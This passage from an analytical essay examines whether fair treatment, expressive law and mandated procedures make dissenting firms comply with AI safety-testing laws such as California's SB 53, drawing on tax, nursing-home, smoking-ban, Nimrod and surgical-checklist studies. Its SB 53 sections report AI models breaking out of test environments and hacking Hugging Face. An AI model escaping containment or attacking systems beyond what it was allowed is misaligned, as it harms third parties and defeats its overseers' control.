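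That may be part of the explanation, but the offer also made compliance much cheaper. For the woman with the A$40,000 bill, c would have fallen a lot. The Tax Office also told investors what would follow from a court ruling if they refused the offer, which probably made a penalty seem more certain. No comparison group was offered the same discount in a disrespectful letter, so we cannot tell how much of the 87% was due to respect and how much to money.

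### People who question the law itself

The investors objected to a ruling more than to tax law as a whole, whereas Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009), in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, studied people who doubt the laws themselves. They argued that earlier research had examined whether people saw authorities as legitimate but had ignored what those people thought of the laws. Using surveys on taxation, social security and policing, they found that fair treatment mattered more for compliance among people who questioned the legitimacy of the laws than among those who accepted it.

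They explained this by social distance, meaning how far people hold themselves apart from an authority. Roughly, someone who accepts the law already feels close to those who enforce it and does not need winning over. Someone who questions the law feels more distant, so a respectful official has more room to win them over, and an insulting one can confirm their low opinion of the whole system.

This finding is encouraging for a regulator facing dissenters, but it concerns how much difference fair treatment makes within each group. People who question a law may still comply less than people who accept it, however well officials treat them.

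This finding also fits poorly with Gur and Jackson's survey, in which a sense of duty to obey made the least difference among people who saw little wrong in the offences. If fair treatment works by creating a sense of duty, it should have little effect on those people. The two findings are easier to reconcile if fair treatment works mostly by removing a grievance.

In *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, Murphy (2016) repeatedly surveyed tax offenders and people who had recently dealt with the police. She drew on Braithwaite's motivational postures to distinguish resistant defiance, which rests on a grievance, from the dismissive defiance of people who have disengaged. Fair treatment reduced resistant defiance over time but not dismissive defiance. Only resistant defiance helped explain the link between fair treatment and self-reported compliance.

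Someone who stops being angry with an agency has one less reason to defy it, but may not have any new reason to obey. If fair treatment mainly reduces anger, it can raise a negative M towards zero but not much further. That would not be enough in the Californian example, where M had to cover most of the cost of the test. In the European example, where the fine alone could make a large company comply, fair treatment could be valuable just by keeping resentment from undoing the fine's effect.

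One of Murphy's results fits this account less well. Fair treatment was just as strongly related to compliance among highly dismissive people as among others, even though it didn't change their attitude. Perhaps many of them were also resistant, since Tan and Braithwaite found that people can hold several postures at once. Respondents also reported their own compliance, which could explain part of the result, because a game player who has found a loophole can sincerely say that he complies.

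An AI executive who thinks officials know nothing about the technology sounds dismissive, and fair treatment may not change that opinion. Fair treatment is more likely to win over an executive who is angry because an agency misread a test result.

### Nursing homes and polluters

Companies might respond differently from taxpayers. Managers who resent how an official treats them can take it out on other people. The director of an American nursing home trade association said that if a home's managers thought a fine unfair, they would recover the money by spending less on meat and eggs, and blame the bureaucrats. Similarly, an AI company whose managers resented a fine could recover the money by cutting its safety team.

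The director's remark comes from *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996), a study of 341 Australian nursing homes. Government teams inspected each home twice, usually 18 to 20 months apart, and rated it on 31 standards covering matters such as health care, privacy and safety. The researchers could therefore see whether compliance had improved without relying on managers' own accounts. They also asked each home's director how fair the process had been.

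Only one aspect of fairness predicted improvement. Homes improved more when their directors felt they had some control over the process, meaning that inspectors had let them give their point of view, taken notice of it and perhaps changed a rating as a result. Consistency, impartiality, respect for rights, the chance to correct mistakes and the directors' ratings of the inspectors' courtesy did not have significant effects of their own.

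Directors' satisfaction with the regulation was more closely related to how fair they thought it was than to how their homes had fared. This should worry a regulator that relies on good manners, because its officials could make managers happier with the system without changing the homes.

Even the result about having a say should be treated with caution. Directors answered most of the fairness questions after the second inspection, so some may have remembered having influence because the inspection had gone well. Listening could also have improved compliance by helping inspectors and managers agree on a practical way to fix a problem, without making anyone feel obliged to obey. And few of these directors were strong dissenters. On average, they agreed with the first inspectors on 28.5 of the 31 ratings.

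Rorie and colleagues surveyed people whose work involved environmental rules at American companies. Of the 7,292 they wrote to, 717 responded, about 12% of those whose letters arrived. Respondents read short stories about a manager and estimated the chance that they themselves would act the same way. In three of the stories the manager broke the law by ignoring an agency's compliance order, mislabelling hazardous waste or releasing a toxic substance into a waterway at 200% above the permitted level. In two others the manager did more than the law required.

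One question asked whether people should comply with the law even when it goes against what they think is right, which is close to the attitude that someone who disagrees with a rule would need in order to follow it. Respondents who agreed more strongly were less likely to say they would ignore the compliance order, but their agreement made no significant difference to whether they said they would mislabel waste or release the toxin. Overall, beliefs about fairness and legitimacy had little effect.

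The researchers suggested that these beliefs matter when a company is dealing directly with an agency. A compliance order comes from a particular agency and requires a response, whereas a mislabelled drum involves no official unless someone discovers it. The pattern also appeared in one of the stories about doing more than the law requires, where respondents who valued being heard by regulators were more willing to tighten security at a chemical store. The researchers thought this would involve consulting the authorities.

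This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Respondents were also more willing to ignore the compliance order than to commit either of the other offences, so their attitudes had more room to make a difference. The study tested eight measures of fairness and legitimacy against three offences. About one of these 24 comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, and three did. All three concerned the compliance order, which is more than chance would suggest but still limited evidence.

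The survey also asked what respondents valued in general, not how any regulator had treated them. Someone can believe strongly that agencies should hold hearings because no agency has ever given them one. A supervisor's request had a more dependable influence on respondents' answers. They were more willing to ignore the order or mislabel the waste when the manager in the story was acting on such a request. An agency that wins over the compliance officer may therefore gain little if the chief executive remains hostile.

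### Goodwill and conduct

MacCoun (2005) counted almost 700 articles by psychologists that mentioned procedural justice by early 2005. This work has not settled whether fair treatment causes compliance. In many studies, people report how an authority treated them and whether they obey it, and those who already like the authority may give favourable answers to both questions. Following the same people over time, as Murphy (2016) did, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

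Experiments can test causation better, and some have had discouraging results. *Institutional legitimacy and procedural justice* reports one designed to test the direction of causation in a dispute over public support for the US Supreme Court. It found no evidence that seeing a procedure as fair made people regard the institution as more legitimate. If that held for regulators too, the first step in Tyler's mechanism would fail. The result may not carry over, however, because people mostly read about the Court but meet an inspector in person.

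Tax experiments have also given mixed results. Murphy describes one by Worsham in which people who experienced unfair enforcement themselves did not cheat more, but those who learned that someone else had been treated unfairly reported more cheating. In policing, where Tyler's ideas have most influenced practice, *Procedural justice and legal compliance* defends fair treatment as valuable whatever its effect on crime, but advises police chiefs to monitor the results closely because the benefits are "still to be demonstrated".

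A regulator has reason to treat companies fairly even if these doubts prove right, since fairness takes little effort and people are entitled to it. But it should not take a friendly relationship as a sign that a company's tests are genuine. A developer that disagrees with the rule can enjoy its meetings with officials, answer their letters promptly and still run the test only as a formality.

### What an AI regulator could do

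Fair treatment requires some contact between the regulator and the company. California's law provides for so little that a company and the state might not seriously discuss the company's tests until there is a lawsuit. The European Commission has the power to evaluate models, which gives its officials more chances to explain themselves but also to offend companies. The Regulatory Review's *Creating Trusted Regulatory Policy* applies fair treatment to how officials design rules as well as how they administer them. An agency could therefore start treating companies fairly before a testing duty takes effect.

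Giving reasons would mean explaining early on which danger a test is meant to detect and why a given result counts as alarming. The Australian investors read years of silence as consent. If an AI agency accepted thin safety frameworks for three years and then penalised the companies that wrote them, it would invite the same reaction, with some justification. After the first filing, the agency could easily send a short letter describing what was missing, while assuming good faith.

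The nursing home study suggests that a hearing helps only if it can change something. Suppose a developer argues that a biology test exaggerates the danger because a student could find the same answers in a textbook. Officials could reply in writing, and replace the questions if the developer is right. This would help most with companies that object to a particular measure. Officials could at least partly resolve Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty, for example. It would help much less with a company that thinks the danger is imaginary, which might use each hearing to weaken or delay the test. The agency would need staff who can recognise a bad technical argument, and a rule that testing continues while they consider an objection.

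Consistent treatment may matter more in AI than in most industries because there are few leading developers and they watch one another closely. If Worsham's result holds for companies, one developer's account of unfair treatment could reduce compliance at the others. A weakness of California's law is that if two developers skip the same test, the state may be able to penalise only the one whose framework promised it. If the penalised developer thinks the test pointless, it will conclude that it should have promised less. Requiring every large developer to run a short list of tests would remove that grievance and reduce the incentive to write a vague framework.

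## Whether a mandate changes the actor's mind

Penalties and fair treatment can lead a company to run a test it still considers useless. A law might also persuade the company that the danger is real. In the decision rule, this would raise p, the company's estimate of the chance of harm. A regulator should prefer this outcome to any other, because a company that believes in a danger has its own reasons to look for it properly.

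### What people can learn from a law

According to McAdams, law informs people as well as coordinating them. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, lists three things people can learn from a law: facts about the world, other people's opinions, and the level of enforcement. A developer might learn nothing about biological weapons from a testing law but still learn that voters are worried about them. If the developer cares about its reputation, that could raise M without changing its view of the danger.

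*The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law* (Dharmapala and McAdams, 2003) uses an old result about majority decisions to explain how a vote could reveal facts. Suppose each legislator has some private information about whether smoking in public places harms bystanders, is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and votes honestly. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one legislator. A citizen who sees a smoking ban pass therefore has reason to take the harm more seriously, even if no legislator knows more than the citizen does.

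If 101 legislators judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If party leaders decide most votes, so that the chamber contains only five independent opinions, the figure drops to 59%. Dharmapala and McAdams also considered complications such as lobbying. A developer whose own lobbyists worked on an AI bill knows a lot about how legislators decided their votes, and may conclude that the result is weak evidence about the danger.

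### Why an expert learns less than a layperson

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. A person multiplies their starting odds that the danger is real by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a developer starts at odds of 1 to 99, or 1%. If it thinks a real danger would have made legislators twice as likely to pass the law, the ratio is 2 and the odds become 2 to 99, or about 2%. From the same starting odds, a serious incident with a ratio of 20 would raise them to 20 to 99, or about 17%.

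Suppose also that skipping the test would cost the company $100 million if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. All these numbers are illustrative.

| What the developer learns | Likelihood ratio | Its belief that the danger is real | Expected loss from skipping the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 1% | $1 million |
| The legislature passed the law | 2 | 2% | $2 million |
| A serious incident occurred | 20 | 17% | $17 million |

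The law doubles the developer's estimate of the risk, but the developer still would not run a $5 million test unless required to. Only after the incident would the developer consider the test worth its cost without a legal requirement.

A layperson who has no idea whether the danger is real starts at even odds. The same law, with the same ratio of 2, raises that person's estimate from 50% to 67%. The ratio is also likely to be lower for the developer. If the legislators relied on testimony from the company's own researchers, the company learns almost nothing from their vote, so its ratio would be close to 1.

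*Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 2,913 participants. Law influenced what participants thought the prevailing norm was, most strongly when the situation was ambiguous and less when they had other relevant information. However, the study measured beliefs about norms, and beliefs about physical danger may respond differently.

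In *Is there an “informative” function of law?*, Tena-Sánchez and León (2018) measured beliefs about danger directly. They told 505 people that three studies had linked LED lights to eye damage and a fourth had found no real evidence of it. Some participants then learned that a "legislative body" of other participants had voted to ban the lights, and others learned that it had voted against a ban. The legislators earned money for voting in line with an expert report, which only some of them had seen beforehand. Everyone then rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly exposure to LED lights raises the chance of cataracts.

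The average rating was 1.73 among people who heard about no vote and 1.98 among those who heard about a ban. This difference is small, and it was statistically significant only after the researchers pooled the two ban groups. People who heard about a vote against the ban averaged 1.74, although the theory predicts that such a vote would reassure them. The averages were also nearly identical whether the legislators who passed the ban had read the report (1.98) or not (1.97), although the theory predicts more alarm if they had read it. So a ban may make people slightly more worried, but apparently not because they reason about how much the legislators knew. The participants had no particular expertise in LED lights, and such a weak effect among laypeople gives little reason to expect a large one among specialists.

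### When the required work produces the evidence

A law that requires testing can also change a developer's mind, because the tests may reveal a dangerous capability that the developer did not expect.

Suppose a good test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it is not. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 16, so it raises the developer's estimate of the danger from 1% to about 14%, while a clean result lowers it to about 0.2%. The developer expects an alarm only about 6% of the time, so it sees the test as a costly way to confirm what it already believes. A regulator who puts the danger at 50% expects an alarm about 43% of the time. The two can therefore agree on how accurate the test is and still disagree about whether it is worth running.

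A clean result from a good test is a sound reason for more confidence, but a poor test can create too much. If a test would catch a real danger only 10% of the time, a clean result should barely lower the developer's estimate of 1%. A developer that treats it like the result of a good test will lower the estimate to 0.2% anyway, and will then cite the result when arguing against the next test.

Unwelcome results sometimes change a company's plans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI found in August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. But two of its models had broken out of a test environment only weeks before, so the company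 was not starting from odds as low as 1 to 99 that such a model was dangerous.

### Attitudes after a contested rule takes effect

Smoking bans provide evidence on whether a mandate changes minds, because researchers surveyed people who had to work under them. In *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers*, Hilton, Semple and colleagues (2007) surveyed 371 Scottish bar workers shortly before the ban of March 2006 and 266 of them again a few months later. Support for the ban rose from 69% to 79%. The share who thought it would hurt business, or had hurt it, fell from 49% to under 20%. But the share who considered the ban necessary to protect workers' health barely changed, from 80% to 81%.

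In terms of the decision rule, the workers lowered their estimate of c, the burden of complying, but did not change their estimate of p. However, 80% were already convinced about health, so that figure had little room to rise. Workers over 30 were more sceptical at the start, and their agreement about health rose from 63% to 73%, but the group had only 73 people and the change was not statistically significant.

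New Zealand banned smoking in bars in December 2004. *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand* (Thomson and Wilson, 2006) describes surveys of 346 bar managers, 44% of whom also owned their bars, before and after the ban. Approval of the ban rose from 44% to 60%, while agreement that bar workers had a right to a smoke-free workplace rose less, from 55% to 62%. Sales in bars and clubs barely changed, although the trade association had predicted heavy losses. The association's chief executive was still complaining about the effect on rural pubs a year later, so an industry's spokesmen can be slower to accept a ban than its members.

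The largest change was among French smokers. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that their support for smoke-free bars rose from 29% before the ban to 61% after it and 77% at a later follow-up. The bans may not fully explain such increases. In New Zealand, public support for smoke-free bars had been growing since 2001, and the government ran advertising campaigns around the time of the ban.

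Researchers tracked opinions about Stockholm's congestion charge, which is not a safety rule, for long enough to test several explanations. In January 2006, the city began charging drivers to cross into the centre. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compiles six surveys, excluding people with no opinion. Support fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% in 2005, just before the charge began, then rose to 53% in 2006, 65% in 2007 and 68% in 2011.

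Support for the charge changed much more than beliefs about its effect on congestion, although most commentators thought people had come to support it because they had seen it work. Traffic into and out of the centre had indeed fallen by about a fifth, but by 2011 beliefs about the effect had slipped back to roughly their 2004 level while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

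Self-interest does not explain the rise either. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from 15% to 53%. These drivers were less likely than others to believe that the charge worked, and their belief changed little once it was in force. Eliasson suspected that people who dislike paying justify their opposition by doubting the effects, like some of Kagan and Scholz's business people. An AI developer that bears the cost of a test may likewise be slower than others to accept that the test is useful.

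Habituation fits the evidence better. People tend to prefer the arrangement they already have, which after 2006 included the charge. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) surveyed Gothenburg residents before and after a similar charge began there in 2013. They found that this preference for the status quo was the main cause of the change in attitudes, and that none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from data on four cities. Resignation may also have contributed, since Eliasson cites research showing that people view road pricing more favourably when they think it is inevitable. Many also forgot their earlier objections. In 2006, 29% of Stockholm respondents said they had become more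 positive that year, but a year later only 13% remembered doing so.

Acceptance of this kind can fade. In a 2014 referendum, 55% of Gothenburg's voters voted to abolish the congestion charge. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) found that support there was falling again by 2016, after the city raised the charge to help pay for transport projects, including an unpopular rail tunnel. In Stockholm, support kept growing. Companies might similarly turn against a safety rule if they came to see it as a source of revenue or a political weapon.

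Regulators can take some comfort from these cases, because opposition may be at its worst just before a rule takes effect, and a company that predicts disaster may find the rule bearable a year later. But most of these people came to accept the rule without changing their minds about the problem it addressed, which is close to capitulation in Braithwaite's sense. That kind of acceptance could be enough for a duty to file a form. But a company has to search hard to find a dangerous capability, and getting used to the duty gives it no new reason to search hard.

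### OpenAI and SB 53

OpenAI's change of position on California's SB 53 does not show that it changed its mind about the risk. In August 2025, before the law passed, its global affairs chief wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The company's accompanying post (OpenAI, 2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". Neither document denied that advanced models could be dangerous. Like Meta, OpenAI was objecting to the rule, whereas Andreessen objected to the idea of a risk.

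On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. About a month earlier, during the breakout, the two models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose any of this.

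If living under the law had changed OpenAI's mind, its opposition should have softened gradually in the months before the breakout, and other companies under the same law should have softened too. The timing counts against this explanation. So does the fact that the breakout fell outside the law, since no duty under SB 53 brought the evidence to light. The law may still have had the same effect as Stockholm's charge, after which politicians stopped arguing about whether to have the charge and began arguing about its design. OpenAI asked for amendments to SB 53 and seems to have taken the law itself for granted.

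If the breakout prompted OpenAI's request for changes to the law, the request should be narrow and closely match what went wrong, and the company should be paying for the same precautions without waiting for a law. Both predictions hold up fairly well. OpenAI defined the incidents as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which fairly describes the attack on Hugging Face. In a public post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, it also said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and Constantin described OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. If a breakout were enough to produce such a request, the other two might have made one too.

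A self-interested OpenAI would support duties that it already meets and that cost its competitors more. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposals could create a "moat" around established firms, though he added that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large companies could bear compliance costs more easily than small ones. Such a barrier would keep out few start-ups at present, because SB 53's framework duty applies only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. A company in OpenAI's position also had a simpler motive, to look responsible after an embarrassing failure.

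OpenAI's next actions fit self-interest somewhat better than a narrow lesson from the breakout. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reported that the company supported four more bills, on matters ranging from independent safety assessments to children's use of companion chatbots, and wanted Congress to set mandatory national rules. A breakout from a test environment gave the company no reason to change its mind about children and chatbots. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, also treated its approach to a chatbot law as part of a wider change of strategy on state regulation.

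The breakout probably explains the content and timing of the August request, while self-interest helps explain why OpenAI wanted a law. If OpenAI had only become more worried about its own models, it could have monitored them without seeking legislation. Since it also wanted a law, it must either worry about other companies' models or see some advantage in binding those companies. Its response to a duty that costs it more than it costs its rivals would help distinguish these motives, as would its response to a proposal in Congress for a weaker national law to replace California's.

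## Following the procedure without the purpose

A developer that still thinks a required test is useless can run it and learn nothing from it. This seldom takes a deliberate decision to cheat. The executives want their best engineers on other work, so they give the job to compliance staff or outside consultants. Those people cannot redesign the product, and they consider the job done once they have written a report. They also know what it should conclude, because the executives have already decided that the product is safe. The regulator cannot easily examine the product, so it checks that the report covers the required headings and accepts it as proof, even though nobody has looked for the danger.

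### Symbols of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) uses a survey of 346 American organisations to explain how such procedures spread. Civil rights law banned discrimination at work but did not make clear how employers had to comply. Employers responded with visible measures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These showed courts and employees that the employer took the law seriously, but managers could often go on hiring and promoting much as before. Edelman called these measures symbolic structures, though she did not mean that they were always ineffective, since a determined officer could make one work.

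In 2011 Edelman and several colleagues analyzed more than 1,000 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more willing to accept a policy or grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked. Employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them. AI developers have a similar opportunity when a law requires a safety framework but lets them decide most of its contents.

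Krawiec was more critical in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). In several fields of US law, a company faces a smaller penalty, or none, if it can show it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good one, and courts and regulators struggle to judge afterwards whether a programme was genuine.

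Reducing penalties for companies with compliance programmes can defeat its own purpose by making it cheaper to break a rule than to obey it. Suppose obeying a rule costs $8 million, and breaking it carries a 10% chance of a $100 million fine. The expected penalty is $10 million, so the company obeys. Now suppose the law halves the fine for any company with a compliance programme, and a programme that exists only on paper costs $1 million. The company can buy the programme, break the rule and expect to pay $6 million, which is less than the cost of obeying.

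Krawiec also said that honest companies waste money, because they must buy elaborate programmes in case an employee breaks the law despite their efforts. She accepted that most managers probably want to prevent violations, but she objected to courts and regulators giving companies so much credit for something outsiders can rarely check.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and collected in a compartment beside a fuel tank, where it touched a hot-air duct at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression.

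The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains that regulations of September 2002 required military aircraft to have a safety case, a document that identifies potentially catastrophic hazards and shows how to control them. The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

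BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. Its list of hazards included a fire started by the hot-air duct (H73), which is probably what destroyed XV230. But the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague note that someone should do further work. H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and it deliberately did not disclose how much remained unresolved.

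The Ministry of Defence's project team should have noticed, but it had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the company's reports carefully, and accepted the work. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The team then had to judge the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said the possibility of an explosion in the compartment had been graded "improbable".

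QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser and approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took no part in preparing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Their p in the decision rule was close to zero before they began, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes them as searching for old design documents that would show the aircraft was safe, and making little effort to find gaps.

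A long record without a disaster is evidence of safety, but this one was weaker than it looked. The hot-air duct dated from about 1969, an air-conditioning unit connected to it from about 1979, and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989. By 2004 the fleet had flown with all three for only about 15 years. In November of that year, while the safety case was still unfinished, a duct in the same hot-air system burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have been a "wake up call".

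The case is an imperfect example of dissent, because nobody seems to have objected to the rule and Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence and cynicism as well as complacency. Budget cuts and constant reorganisation had also distracted the ministry from safety. Yet the belief that the aircraft was safe helps explain why three organisations could all neglect the same job without anyone raising concerns. Haddon-Cave had the benefit of hindsight when he concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, but H73 was already on the list.

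In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described similar failings across military safety cases. Secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared some of them, and auditors tended to check the process and ignore the substance. A former railway inspector had told an earlier inquiry, into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

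Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" when people used them properly. He wanted the armed services to write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to rename them "risk cases". The new name was meant to stop authors from assuming safety at the outset, since an author who has to argue that the risks are under control must at least say what they are.

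### Surgical checklists in Ontario

Haddon-Cave could trace one failure through its documents, but a single crash is little evidence of how often required procedures fail. Surgical checklists allow a broader test, because researchers can count deaths before and after hospitals adopt them.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. They checked who the patient was, whether antibiotics had been given and whether all the sponges were accounted for. Deaths fell by almost half after the hospitals introduced the checklist.

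Hospitals around the world soon adopted checklists. In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, starting in July 2010. Hospitals typically asked a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to record whether each team had completed the list. Reported use was 92% in the three months before July and never fell below 98% afterwards.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist and the other starting three months after. They adjusted the results for differences in the patients and operations.

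| | WHO study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Support for staff | Local project leader, management backing, training and visits | Some education at most hospitals, but no required team training |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. The odds of death were 9% lower after hospitals introduced the checklists, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. The checklists may therefore have saved some lives, but the data are hard to reconcile with a drop nearly as large as the one in the WHO study.

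One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape took this view of the reported figures in an editorial, summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The WHO study gives it some support, since teams using the checklist carried out all six of the basic safety steps being tracked for only 57% of patients. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in just 39% of operations, and only the patients with a completed list had lower odds of death. However, staff may be most likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger, and the Ontario researchers thought this kind of selection probably explained much of the difference.

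One result in their own data counts against the box-ticking explanation. They assumed that hospitals which adopted the checklist early were more enthusiastic about it, but found that these hospitals did not benefit more. If the reluctant hospitals had only been ticking boxes, the enthusiastic ones should have done better. But the adoption date is a crude measure of enthusiasm, because more than a third of the hospitals started in the same month, and an enthusiastic hospital can still employ surgeons who think the checklist is a waste of time.

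The checklist may also be less effective than the WHO study suggested. Staff in that study knew that researchers were measuring their results, which can itself improve performance, and the researchers did not assign the checklist at random. At one hospital, teams carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Either something other than those six steps improved there, or the fall was partly luck.

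Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain from the checklist, but that cannot be the whole explanation. In the WHO study's high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a Chilean hospital where the odds of death fell by almost 30%, suggests that checklists help most where care has room to improve. Yet among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate started at 1.71%, slightly higher than in the WHO study overall, and fell only to 1.58%.

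A later review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed results. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a more favourable study of a national programme in Scotland, which linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths, with no similar trend among other patients. The checklist was part of a wider safety strategy, though, so other measures may explain some of the fall.

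The Ontario study cannot show that surgical teams followed the checklist without regard for its purpose, because the researchers did not observe the operations or ask surgeons what they thought of the checklist. But a regulator who saw only the reported compliance rate of 98% would have expected a large improvement in safety, and the study found no measurable improvement.

### When companies keep their promises

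In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked for conditions that lead companies to carry out their commitments. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had committed to self-regulate by looking for their own violations and reporting them to the government in return for lower penalties, and Short and Toffel examined which of those plants then improved.

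Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

Surveillance helped and threats did not, perhaps because a manager who makes a promise under threat only wants the threat to go away. Once it has, the manager has little reason to keep the promise, but inspectors who return repeatedly can discover that the company has broken it. Short and Toffel thought that explicit threats could also weaken a company's own motivation to do the right thing. Alternatively, regulators may have threatened the plants they trusted least, which would produce the same pattern even if the threats did no harm.

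These commitments were voluntary, whereas a company that disagrees with the rules writes its safety documents because the law requires them. It is more like the plants that promised under threat, so a regulator should expect less follow-through from it than the average plant showed. The study suggests that regular inspections would work better than a stern letter before the filing deadline. The regulator should be especially reluctant to accept another written commitment from a company that has broken earlier ones.

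### What hollow compliance leaves behind

Defenders of paperwork can reply that even a hollow procedure leaves a record. BAE Systems had listed H73 as unresolved two years before XV230 caught fire, and a careful reader at the ministry could have asked why. After the crash, Haddon-Cave could establish who had done what, and he singled out ten people for significant criticism. Managers who expect such scrutiny have a reason to take more care, even if they think the procedure is pointless.

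The law may also lead a company to create a job for someone who takes it seriously. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested a version of this idea in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), using data on 708 American workplaces. They found that making particular staff or committees responsible for diversity led to broader gains for women and Black employees in management than diversity training did. A safety officer hired to satisfy a regulator might also achieve more than a compulsory course, if the officer has some authority.

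A company that publishes a false account of its tests also takes on legal risk. California's SB 53, for example, forbids large AI developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. In the decision rule, this raises the expected penalty for a hollow test, but only if the company has claimed something definite, since a promise to assess risks "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

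Despite these benefits, a hollow document can reassure people who ought to worry. Haddon-Cave thought safety cases had become "positively dangerous" for this reason. Without a safety case, somebody at the ministry might have looked harder at an ageing aircraft that carried fuel close to a hot pipe. The record of H73 helped the inquiry but not the crew, because nobody with the power to ground the aircraft acted on it. Hollow compliance is therefore useful mainly where an outsider will read the documents before an accident and can demand answers.

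### Signs an outsider can look for

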